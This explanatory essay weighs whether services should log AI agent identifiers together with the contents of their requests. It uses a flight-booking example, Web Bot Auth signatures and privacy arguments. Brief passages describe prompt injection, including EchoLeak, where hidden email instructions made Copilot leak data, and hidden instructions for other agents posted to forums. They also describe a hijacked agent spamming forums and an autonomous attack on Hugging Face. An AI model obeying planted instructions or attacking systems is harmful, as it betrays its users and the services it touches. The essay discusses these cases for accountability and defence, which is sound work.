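# Logging AI agent identifiers together with the contents of their requests

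## What a service can record about a request from an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf. It can open web pages, fill in forms, edit files and call the programming interfaces (APIs) that companies provide so outside software can use their systems. The agent takes most of these actions by sending requests over the internet to a service, which is the website, interface or tool that receives the request and can log it. Services have long kept such logs to trace faults and count visitors. When an agent buys the wrong thing or deletes the wrong file, the service's log may be the only record of the request apart from those kept by the agent's own company.

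*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example in which a person asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The person wants a refund but cannot find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

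The traveller here is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. An agent's provider is the company or person that runs it, so the traveller's assistant and the agency's booking agent have different providers. The airline is the service. It receives the request from the agency's agent and has no direct contact with the traveller's assistant. The delegation chain is the ordered list of who passed authority to whom, from the traveller through both agents.

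An instance is one running copy of an agent, such as a single chat session. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) tie an instance to one user and one history of interaction. They note that two instances of the same product can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. A service therefore can't tell such instances apart by product name alone.

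### What arrives with a request

On the web, a request is a short message in a format called HTTP. It has a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), the path of the page or function the sender wants, labelled lines called headers, and sometimes a body with text or files. The service receives this message and the network address it came from, but not the conversation in which the principal gave instructions or a record of the agent's visits to other services.

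The contents of a request are what the agent asked for or sent. Other data about the request, such as its time, network address and outcome, is metadata. The two can overlap. For example, the web address for a fare search often includes the dates and destinations, so an ordinary log that keeps whole web addresses also keeps some contents.

The oldest clue to the sender is the IP address, the number to which the service sends its reply. It identifies a network, but often nothing narrower. Many agents run on rented cloud machines, where the cloud company owns the address and the agent's provider republishes it in its own list. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that little ties that list to the business that rents the machines. Nottingham (2026) adds in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a site blocking an address also blocks everyone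 else who uses it, and that a provider who has to change addresses must build a reputation again. A sender cannot easily fake an address and still get the reply, but can rent one or route traffic through someone else's. Checking the address works best for large companies with known networks. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, used Microsoft's own lookup tool to confirm that one visitor to a test page was Microsoft's search crawler, and confirmed another as Yandex's by looking up the domain name registered to its address.

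The User-Agent string is a header that identifies the sender's software. An accurate string identifies a product, but the sender can put anything there. Even the developer of a legitimate agent has a reason to make it look like an ordinary browser, since some pages display properly only for browsers. In Willison's log, the ChatGPT agent's User-Agent indicated Chrome on a Mac, while another header in the same request gave the operating system as Linux. For the agents it hosts, Google includes "Google-Agent" in a string that otherwise looks like Chrome's.

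An API key identifies an account. It is a secret string that a service gives to a registered customer, whose software then sends it with every request. The service can't distinguish the customer from someone who has copied the key, and the key doesn't help other services recognise the same agent. If the booking agency runs twenty agents on one key, the airline can't tell from the key which agent sent a request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

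OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you allow or deny an app access to your calendar. When the user approves, a login system issues a token, which the agent attaches to its requests. A token can include the account that gave permission, the permitted actions and an expiry time, and some tokens also have a field for the party acting on the account holder's behalf. OAuth therefore comes closer than the other signals to identifying the principal, though it identifies only an account. Outsiders cannot forge a properly signed token, but they can often use a stolen one. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks a way to chain several, which the flight booking needs.

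Auth0, a company that sells login systems, logs an agent's identifier when it issues a token for that agent, including when the agent exchanges a user's token for one of its own. This entry records only that the token was issued, so a service has to match it to its own request log to learn what the agent did with the token.

Workload identity identifies individual running processes. In SPIFFE, the best-known system, an issuing authority checks a program's properties as it runs and then gives it a short-lived certificate. One agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and these certificates distinguish them. The certificates are hard to forge, but Otsuka and colleagues stress that they prove only that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection and don't guarantee what it will do next. A process also may not match an instance in Chan and colleagues' sense,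 since one program can serve many chat sessions. Each identifier belongs to a trust domain, roughly the territory of one issuing authority, so the airline would have to accept the agency's authority before it could rely on the certificate. An internet draft that Sheffer (2026) circulated in April describes how to use signatures to attach such credentials to web requests.

### Signed requests and Web Bot Auth

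A digital signature lets a sender prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) sets out the standard way to do this for web requests. The sender chooses which parts of the message to cover, such as the host name, method and path, then writes them into a string in a fixed order and signs the string. The service rebuilds the string from the message it received and checks the signature against the sender's public key. The check fails if anyone changed a covered part on the way, but it doesn't detect changes to the rest of the message.

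Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated traffic. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still drafting it. In the September 2026 draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, a signed request carries three extra headers:

- `Signature-Agent` holds a web address at which the provider publishes its public keys.
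- `Signature-Input` lists the covered parts, the fingerprint of the key, and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
- `Signature` holds the signature.

The service fetches the keys from that address, picks the one with the right fingerprint and verifies the signature. It can store the keys for later requests. It should log the address as the identifier, because the provider can then replace its keys and remain recognisable. A sender can write any address, so the address does not show who sent the request until the service has made this check, and the draft forbids services to base any policy on an unverified address.

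A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also leaves out the body of the request, which normally holds the details of a booking, unless the agent adds a digest (a short fingerprint of the body) and signs that too. The draft does not require a digest, on the ground that most automated traffic only fetches pages. A signature that covers only the host name also remains valid for any other request to that host until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. If the airline stores a verified signature next to a booking order but the signature does not cover a digest, the airline can show whose key signed the request but not that the key's holder wrote that order.

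Chan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fraud. In ID spoofing, an attacker invents an identifier and presents it as the provider's. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine identifier to their own instance. Web Bot Auth addresses ID spoofing, but an attacker can still commit instance spoofing, at least for a while, by capturing and resending a signature with loose limits on where and how long it can be used. The signature on the ChatGPT request that Willison logged had fairly tight limits, since it covered the host, method and path and expired after an hour.

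The signatures now in use identify a company or a product line. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, all requests from its cloud browser point to the same ChatGPT domain, and none of the three signature headers has a field for a user or a session. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and classes the access as "intermediary", its term for bots that end users can control. The signer is therefore not the party giving the instructions. Google signs only some of its agents' requests, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, domain lookups and User-Agent strings too. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender.

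### The parts of a full identifier

An agent identifier is the data in a request that indicates which agent is making it, with or without cryptographic proof. The full identifier includes every part of that data, exactly as received. No single signal supplies all the parts today.

| Part | In the flight example | What can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The booking agency | A Web Bot Auth signature; less surely, an IP address |
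| Product and version | The agency's booking agent, version 3.1 | The User-Agent string; a separate signing key for each product |
| Instance | The run that handled this order | Workload identity, or a label that the provider assigns |
| Reference to the principal | A code that stands for the traveller | An OAuth token |
| Delegation chain | Traveller, assistant, agency's agent | Nested fields in an OAuth token; proposed headers |

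There is demand for the information in the table's lower rows. Google's anti-abuse team complained in slides for an IETF meeting, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), that agent platforms mix many users' traffic, so a site has to penalise everyone for the behaviour of a few. The team asked for a way to tell users apart by pseudonym, said it did not need to know who they were, and hoped eventually to see every agent behind a request. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes standard headers in which an agent would declare its identity, the human it represents and its intent.

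Identifying an agent, authorising it and identifying its principal are three separate tasks that are easily confused. When a travel agency's agent books a flight, a verified signature from the agency establishes which company's agent is calling. An authorisation token can establish whether the agent may spend the traveller's money, even if the airline doesn't know which agent holds the token. Neither the signature nor the token identifies the traveller, whose name the airline may need only to print the ticket.

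Multiple signatures on a request do not prove that one signer authorised another to act for it. Meunier and Major describe a request that Alice's agent sends through a remote browser, which another company runs in the cloud. Both the agent and the browser sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The receiving site can verify that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but it has no proof that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

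### One booking, three log entries

Here is how the airline might log the order for the business-class ticket. The entries are invented, and the longer ones borrow several field names from Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records. An ordinary web log would hold something like this:

```
203.0.113.24 [14/Nov/2026:10:02:11 +0000]
"POST /bookings HTTP/1.1" 201 "AgencyBot/3.1"
```

The airline can work out from this when the order came, from which network, and that it succeeded (201 is the code for "created"). It also has a product name that anyone could have typed. Its reservation system will hold the ticket, with the cabin and the passenger's name, so the airline knows what it sold, but the log doesn't record what the agency's agent ordered.

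With the full identifier but no contents, the entry grows:

```
time:              2026-11-14 10:02:11 UTC
address:           203.0.113.24
request:           POST /bookings
outcome:           201
provider:          agency.example (signature verified)
product:           AgencyBot 3.1
instance:          run-7f3a
on_behalf_of:      traveller-58c2
delegation_chain:  traveller-58c2 > assistant.example/s91
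                   > agency.example/run-7f3a
trace_id:          trace-abc
```

From this entry, the airline knows whom to contact, which run of the agency's agent placed the order, and which company provided the assistant. It can also find everything else that run did on its site, including whether it searched for fares before booking. Linking records in this way is called correlation. Companies can also correlate records with each other. For example, if a hotel receives the same traveller code, it and the airline can match their records of that person. A pairwise identifier, which differs for each service, prevents this unless the records share another value, such as the trace number. The signature verifies only the provider, and in this example the agency states the rest without proof.

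Adding the contents gives the fullest version:

```
(all fields above, plus)
contents:
  route:           Lisbon to Oslo
  date:            2026-12-03
  cabin:           business
  cancellable:     no
  price_limit:     none
  passenger:       A. Traveller
```

The airline can now compare the order with the sale. In this case the agency's agent ordered a non-cancellable business-class seat and the airline's agent supplied one, so the mistake happened earlier. If the order had been for "economy, cheapest available", the airline's agent would be at fault. The airline still cannot tell from this entry whether the traveller's assistant or the agency's agent garbled the request, because the message between those two never passed through the airline. To find out, an investigator needs the agency's records, and perhaps those of the assistant's provider, with the trace number to link them. Linked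 records that let an outsider reconstruct and check what happened are called an audit trail.

People disagree about how much of this the airline should keep. Some argue that services should keep the full identifier and the contents together, because an investigator who has only one of them cannot establish both who made a request and what they asked for. Others argue that services should record as little as they can and delete it soon, because a log of agents' requests also shows what people want, buy and worry about. Still others reply that even the most complete ordinary log requires trusting whoever keeps it, and that records must be provable, for instance through a transparency log, an append-only register that proves a record existed at a given time.

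## The case for recording the full identifier with the contents

Supporters of keeping the identifier and the contents together argue that each is of limited use without the other. If the airline keeps only the identifier, it can show that run-7f3a of the agency's agent placed an order at 10:02. But if the agency insists that the order was for economy, the airline's only evidence is the ticket that its own agent sold. If the airline keeps only the contents, it can show that somebody ordered a non-cancellable business-class seat, but it can't tell whom to ask about the order or whether the same run made the same mistake forty times that morning.

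Two separate logs don't solve this unless something links them. If they share only a timestamp, the airline has to guess which agent sent each order in that second. Advocates therefore want the identifier and the contents in one entry, or in entries that share a reference number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim as establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation".

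### How the proposal developed

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governing agents requires information about who uses them, where, how and why. They proposed attaching identifiers to what agents send out, monitoring agents in real time, and logging their inputs and outputs. For API requests, they thought a simple header could carry the identifier. They saw a role for services' logs as well as providers', because a provider's log shows more about how a tool changes the agent's behaviour, while a service's log shows more about the tool's effects. They did not call for immediate adoption, and they wanted more detail recorded for riskier activities.

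In the same year, Chan and colleagues described the identifier itself in detail in *IDs for AI Systems*. It has one part shared by all copies of a system and another unique to each instance. It can also link an instance to the one that created it and to any it creates, so an investigator can trace a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job) back to its origin. They were again cautious, suggesting limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and they wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs.

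Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add identity binding, which means checking a person's or company's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. The service doesn't need to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when somebody needs it for legal action.

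In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) asked what an investigator would need to explain why an agent caused harm. Much of what they identified was contents, such as prompts, outputs and the material that tools returned. They wanted developers to store these with timestamps and session identifiers.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) label two controls "foundational" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for the Australian government. The controls are identifiers fine enough to tell instances apart and execution-chain logging, which records each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs in order. They apply the label first to an organisation that runs every agent in a system and can log them all. When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody can log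 them all, so they ask each participant to sign a record of what its own agents did and rely on a shared identity system to link the records.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) goes a step further and asks services to log other people's agents. The organisation that receives a request keeps a signed log, and each entry holds the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. A hash lets someone check a copy of the contents but doesn't reveal them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for logging the caller's identity together with a description of the task, but its sample record has a field for the skill the caller used and none for the description. So even people who agree on logging the identifier with the contents don't all want to keep the full text.

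### Holding someone responsible

In the dispute over the flight, the airline uses the ticket number in the complaint to find the order. The order matches the sale, so the airline's own agent wasn't at fault, and the airline passes the run number to the agency that signed the request. The agency then looks up what its agent received from the traveller's assistant, so the airline doesn't need to see the traveller's conversation.

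Hood (2026), an internet draft with no official standing, describes a dispute in which one company asserts that an agent took an action and the operator denies the connection. A verified identifier would settle whether the agent was the operator's. But the operator could accept that it was and still dispute what the agent asked for. Only the contents of the request can settle that, and they are convincing evidence only if the signature covers them.

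Reid and colleagues give an example where the fault lies with the buyer. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. If the seller had logged the agent's identifier with the contents of its requests, it could show that the buyer's agent agreed to the price and so defend the sale. Only the buyer's system holds the changed limit, so the buyer would need its own records to find out why the agent overspent.

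Penalising a repeat offender requires a longer-lived part of the identifier. An instance may exist for only minutes, so a ban on run-7f3a achieves nothing once that run ends. The airline needs the reference to the principal to notice that one customer has made and abandoned two hundred bookings through different runs. The contents of the requests then help it tell a ticket scalper from a travel office whose conference moved to another city. Reid and colleagues observe that without stable identifiers, an agent can cheat and present itself as a different agent next time.

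Chan and colleagues expect this to help honest users too, since a business may be more willing to deal with agents if it knows it can seek redress from someone. They compare this to ride-hailing, where passengers accept a ride from a stranger partly because the company has verified the driver.

The record can still fail to identify who was responsible. Reid and colleagues list agents that share a login, and agents that serve many people without recording whom each task was for. In those cases, the airline can trace a request only as far as the agency. Some harms also arise from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step, so better logs won't identify a single culprit. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that investigators should not treat an identifier as the sole or conclusive evidence, because someone may have stolen or forged it.

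### Stopping an incident and finding its cause

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that makes recommendations for its user across many websites. It malfunctions, or someone hijacks it, and it starts to spam discussion forums and send malformed requests. With a joined record, a forum could respond in five steps:

1. It detects the problem. A flood of posts shows up in the metadata, but a single post with hidden instructions for other agents shows up only in the contents.
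2. It searches for every other request from the same instance, including the ones that looked harmless.
3. It blocks that instance and leaves the provider's other customers alone.
4. It sends the identifier and the offending requests to the provider, which may have heard about the same identifier from other sites. The provider can then shut the agent down and tell the user.
5. It helps the provider reconstruct the cause by matching each request to what the agent was doing at the time.

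Recording the full identifier with the contents matters because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts it, the unit of harm is a sequence rather than a single action. For example, it is ordinary for an agent to read a customer list and then send an email, unless the email contains the list. A service that receives both requests can connect them if they carry the same instance identifier, and if it kept the contents, it can see that the email contained the list.

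The fourth step goes beyond what a service can do with its existing tools. The service can revoke an API key or block an address, but the agent can still move to another site. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an OAuth token can't link one agent's activity across different services. A regulator could also use the identifier. In an example from *Visibility into AI Agents*, the regulator receives reports of a financial scam, uses the identifier in the transactions to look up the agent's provider, and asks the provider to investigate or shut the agent down.

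For the fifth step, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says organisations should identify the agent, reconstruct the sequence of actions, determine which controls failed, and only then assign accountability to a human owner. They need the full identifier to identify the agent and assign accountability, and the contents to reconstruct the actions and determine which controls failed.

*IDs for AI Systems* also describes a harder case, in which a user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the providers and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The authors concede that investigators might reach the same person through internet addresses, so in this case the identifiers mainly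 save time. A scammer could avoid the identifiers by running the agents privately, unless the telephone company refused service to agents without IDs.

In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company's security team rebuilt a timeline of around 17,600 logged events. This was a detailed record of what happened, but it didn't show who was behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that produced the attack. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Who Owns This Agent?* that attribution came only when the two investigations connected, because the traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as responsible. An agent that is breaking into a company may not send a truthful identifier, though, so the case is better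 evidence that the missing identifier is a problem than that a logging rule would solve it.

### What a shortened identifier loses

A service that keeps only the provider's name from the identifier saves space and protects some privacy, but it can't single out an instance. When one of the agency's runs goes wrong, the airline has to block the whole agency or put up with the problem, which is the situation Google's anti-abuse team complained about. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares instance identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which let you stop one frozen program without switching off the computer.

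A log that records only the agent that made the final call loses the delegation chain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an API that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but not that A started the task or that the system chose the add-on while running. The paper proposes measuring this loss with attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and attribution chain depth, the average number of links recovered. If an airline could recover the whole chain for 60 of 100 orders, its completeness would be 0.6.

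The chain also determines what the last agent was allowed to do. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, requires every log entry to carry a list *P* = [*p*₀, *p*₁, …, *pₖ*], where *p*₀ is the original principal and each later item is an agent one step further down. The entry also distinguishes the agent that chose the action from the agent that carried it out. An agent's authority is the intersection of the permissions along the list, so it can do only what everyone above it could also authorise. If the traveller allows €500 for the flight and the agency lets its agent spend up to €5,000, the limit for this booking is €500, but a record of the agency's agent alone would make a €2,000 ticket look permissible.

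Longer identifiers don't always connect related instances. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that a user can break the link between two instances by copying text from one chat into a new one, and that detecting this could require a provider to compare users' inputs for similarities. The full identifier also makes it easier to follow a person from site to site, a central objection of those who want services to record less.

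### Informing the public

Services could also use joined records to show the public how people are using agents. Chan and colleagues suggested in *Visibility into AI Agents* that summary statistics could show governments and the public how much agents are used in high-risk settings. A bank, for instance, could use the identifiers to separate agents from people and the contents to separate balance checks from loan applications. It could then publish monthly totals without releasing any individual record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes using separate data on agents' transactions to study how agents affect the economy.

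Which parts of the identifier are logged affects whether such totals can count requests, agents or people. One booking may take fifty requests, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of agents, and one person may run many agents. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Counting each agent as a separate user would have overstated the number of users by a factor of nearly ninety.

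Recording the full identifier with the contents would also allow more detailed incident reports. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend on news coverage and voluntary submissions, and don't contain activity logs. They cite two accidents involving the same kind of self-driving vehicle. A coarse classification would file both as collisions with a similar technical cause, although in one the vehicle braked unexpectedly and in the other it misidentified a stop sign. They also discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories left out the details that would show how and why the assistant had complied.

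Some harms appear only in aggregate and after a long time. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of hiring agents whose bias becomes clear only when someone compares many companies, and concludes that logs may need to be kept long after the agents stop running. This is a lot to ask, since it means keeping records of people who did nothing wrong in case a pattern emerges later. The case for recording full contents is also weakest here, because a bank can count loan applications by sorting each request into a category on arrival, without storing the application next to an identifier.

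### What investigators need and who has it

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors from its task, tools and surroundings, and cognitive errors from how it handled the information it had. They then list the evidence that would help identify each kind of cause. They address the list to developers and providers, but several items come from the service.

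| Evidence | Example from a booking | Who is best placed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the model's written reasoning | The agent took "flexible" to refer to dates | Provider |
| Model version, settings and change history | An update came out the day before | Provider |
| Requests and responses | The order and the confirmation | Both |
| State of the tool before, during and after | What was in the shopping cart | Service |
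| Errors and their causes | A bot-detection system hid the cheap fares | Service |
| Stored data used for personalisation | The site remembered an earlier choice of cabin | Service |

The provider sees only part of the service's side through the agent. Many agents operate a browser and log their activity as screenshots. Ezell and colleagues point out that such a log may not show whether the user or the agent had agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Similarly, the agency might see that its agent received no economy fares without learning whether the cabin was full or the airline's defences against bots had shortened the list. The airline might be at fault in the second case but not in the first.

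For a full investigation, the airline would therefore have to keep the request, the response it sent, and some record of its own state at the time. Most proposals for logging "contents" require less than this.

### Why providers' logs may not be enough

An obvious objection is that the provider already has a better record, which includes the account, the instructions, the model's reasoning and the requests, while each service has only part of this. If a thousand services each store their part, the data can leak from a thousand places. This is a strong objection, because only the provider's evidence can show why the agent misread an instruction, and a service that can give the provider a time and a run number may not need much else.

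Advocates reply first that the provider can't see everything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that if agent A sends a malicious prompt to agent B, A's provider doesn't observe what happens to B. The company that hosts an agent's language model may see even less. According to Chocron and colleagues, it sees the calls to its model but not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. It also can't easily use a victim's description to find the right session among many simultaneous ones. A full identifier in the service's log would solve that problem, but this is a reason to keep the identifier, not the contents.

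Providers may also delete their logs too soon. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a traveller books in November for a trip in March and notices a mistake at check-in, a 30-day log of the booking will already be gone. Providers could fix this by keeping logs for longer, without services logging anything, although this would shift the privacy risk to providers rather than remove it.

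The conflict of interest is harder to fix. Ezell and colleagues say that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of their findings, and in the flight dispute the agency would be handing over evidence against itself. The airline also has a conflict, since it wants to keep the fare. It helps to have two records from parties who would not want to falsify them in the same direction. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar check within a single system. The agent writes its own account, while separate software captures its tool calls, commands and file changes. After the session, another program compares the two and scores how faithful the agent's account was. A service's log could serve as the independent capture, provided that nobody altered it later. Reid and colleagues would have each organisation sign its records, but they note that a signature only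 commits the signer to an account and doesn't prove that the action happened.

When people run agents on their own computers, the provider and the principal are the same person, and no outside company holds a complete log. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that reports from the services such agents contact could fill the gap. The request contents a service records may be the only independent evidence of what one of these agents asked for. But Reid and colleagues point out that self-hosted agents have no equivalent of the commercial platforms that issue identifiers to their own agents, so the service is least likely to receive a full identifier in the cases where its record would matter most. By contrast, a routine fare search by a large company's agent will probably include the identifier, and the company will have its own log for at least a few weeks, so the airline's copy of the search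 adds little unless the two companies end up in a dispute.

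## The case for recording as little as possible

Searching for a flight by hand leaves a record of the pages visited, but sending an agent may also leave a statement of what the person wants and why. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, contrasts learning that a person visited several airline websites with learning that they asked for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. The request reveals the person's aims and constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. Flanagan points out that no company involved in the booking needs all of this, but that somebody may be able to piece it together as agents pass instructions and permissions along.

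How much a request reveals depends on how the agent writes it. A careful agent would send the airline a date, a route and perhaps a price limit, without mentioning the interview. An agent that writes to another agent in ordinary language may include all of the background.

### Whether a service needs to identify the agent

Flanagan lists several reasons to identify agents: to settle who is liable when something goes wrong, to serve agents more efficiently, to keep out malicious requests, and to protect a business model. Each requires different information, and some don't require the service to identify the agent. The airline can offer a simpler page format knowing only that the visitor is software. It needs proof of authority rather than a name to accept a €500 booking, and it can cope with a flood of requests by counting them for a few minutes and then deleting the counts.

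Liability is the clearest reason to keep a lasting record, and Flanagan considers it perhaps the most compelling one when an agent does something consequential. The argument for keeping little therefore still allows some records, but whoever wants to store a piece of data must justify storing it.

Recording as little as possible is an old principle in internet engineering. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) is guidance for people who design technical standards, published by the Internet Architecture Board, a senior committee in that field. It defines data minimisation as collecting, using, disclosing and storing the least data that a task requires. Cooper and colleagues think the most direct way for designers to achieve this is to make people harder to identify, for example by replacing identifiers regularly. They also ask anyone who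 recommends logging in a standard to weigh its benefits against the chance that someone will break into the log.

Some proposals for agent identity accept the principle of recording as little as possible but leave others to apply it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending a common login standard so that every identity token must include the agent's provider, model and instance, and whoever delegated the task. It recommends stating the purpose too. Its privacy section warns that these details could let different services track an agent, and that delegation chains could expose users' relationships and the inner workings of organisations. It advises including only what a service needs to decide whether to authorise a request. That advice is hard to reconcile with the compulsory instance identifier, which the proposal justifies as an aid to tracking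 and auditing.

### How separate errands become a profile

Cooper and colleagues warn that long-lived identifiers make correlation easier. Suppose that four services log the same traveller's assistant in one week, each with the full identifier and the contents. These entries are invented:

```
airline     traveller-58c2   Lisbon to Oslo, out 3 Dec, back 4 Dec
hotel       traveller-58c2   one night, step-free room
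pharmacy    traveller-58c2   insulin, enough for two days' travel
recruiter   traveller-58c2   confirm interview, Oslo, 4 Dec, 09:00
```

Each company learns only a little, but anyone who holds all four entries learns that a person with diabetes, who may have trouble with stairs, is looking for a job abroad. The airline also has the passenger's name, which now applies to the other three entries too. Cooper and colleagues call this step identification. They describe how a website that doesn't ask visitors to log in can find out who they are by matching its logs with those of a website that does.

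This could happen without the four companies conspiring, because one company might own two of them or a data broker might buy the records. Flanagan notes that an industry already collects people's web activity and draws inferences from it, and worries that agent identifiers would let that industry connect a person's activities across different parts of their life.

The danger depends on how long each part of the identifier lasts. If the label run-7f3a expires when the errand ends, it connects only the requests made for that errand. The code for the traveller, which a service needs to recognise a repeat offender, may last for years, so the part most useful against abuse is also the most useful for tracking. An instance can also be long-lived. If a personal assistant keeps one continuous history with its user, its instance identifier works much like a customer number that every service shares.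 Pairwise identifiers, which differ for each service, would make direct matching harder, but the dates and the city in these entries might still be enough to link them.

A fuller log makes much more difference for requests that don't end in a transaction, such as a search for debt advice or a question about the price of a medical test, than for a completed booking, where the airline's reservation system already has the passenger's name. Supporters of fuller records can reply that websites already record addresses, set cookies and ask people to open accounts, and Flanagan accepts that web browsing has had this problem for years. But a visitor who made such requests by hand, without an account, might have left only a network address and a browser type.

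### What the service itself might do with the record

A company that keeps these records may also be tempted to use them for something other than their original purpose. Cooper and colleagues call this secondary use when the person hasn't consented to it. An airline that keeps agents' requests in case of disputes could also use them to set prices. With a year of requests linked to agents' identifiers, it could work out that a particular traveller's agent always accepts the first offer below its limit, and stop offering that agent discounts. A ban on logging wouldn't prevent all such pricing. If an agent reveals that it may spend up to €500, the airline has a reason to quote €495, and could do so on the spot without storing anything.

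Services also have a commercial reason to treat some agents badly. An agent that compares prices across many shops and buys without its user seeing an advertisement or an upgrade is, in Flanagan's words, "a rather interesting challenge to some existing business models". To turn such an agent away, a shop needs only the provider's name when the request arrives. The log helps the shop decide which agents to turn away, because it shows which ones look at everything and buy only the cheapest item. If the shop has its own agent, it can use the same information against competitors. The shop may also have a good reason to block an agent, such as one that places orders and then cancels them, and an outsider may struggle to tell which reason was the real one.

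People who depend on agents have the most at stake. One of Flanagan's examples is a person who needs help navigating websites because of a disability. The risk depends on the size of what Cooper and colleagues call an anonymity set, the group of people whom an observer can't tell apart. The name of a general-purpose assistant with a hundred million users reveals almost nothing about any of them, but the name of an agent designed for blind users reveals a probable disability to every website the agent visits. An instance identifier reduces the group to one person. Other people can avoid an agent log by doing a sensitive errand themselves, but someone who can't use the website unaided has to either be logged or go without.

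Agents also make it harder for people to find out what services hold about them, a problem that Cooper and colleagues call exclusion. The traveller never visits the airline's website, so only the agent sees the privacy notice, and it may accept the terms without telling the traveller. Loosemore (2026) offers a partial remedy in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses. The service would check what the person had permitted, keep the evidence, and send the person a receipt they could use to see, challenge or stop what the agent did in their name. On this view, a record can protect the user as well as the company. But the user could keep the receipt, so the service would still have to justify keeping its own copy.

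### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A service may plan to use its log only for disputes and delete it after a month, but a court can override both plans. The clearest example so far involves a provider's chat records rather than a service's request records.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out whether it had reproduced their work. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. The answers did not satisfy her, and *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might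 require it. As Willison noted, this included supposedly temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, which the company had previously kept for 30 days.

OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive". Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang answered that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought one could infer that some users wanted to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. On that reasoning, a court can treat users' wish to delete their chats as one reason to preserve them.

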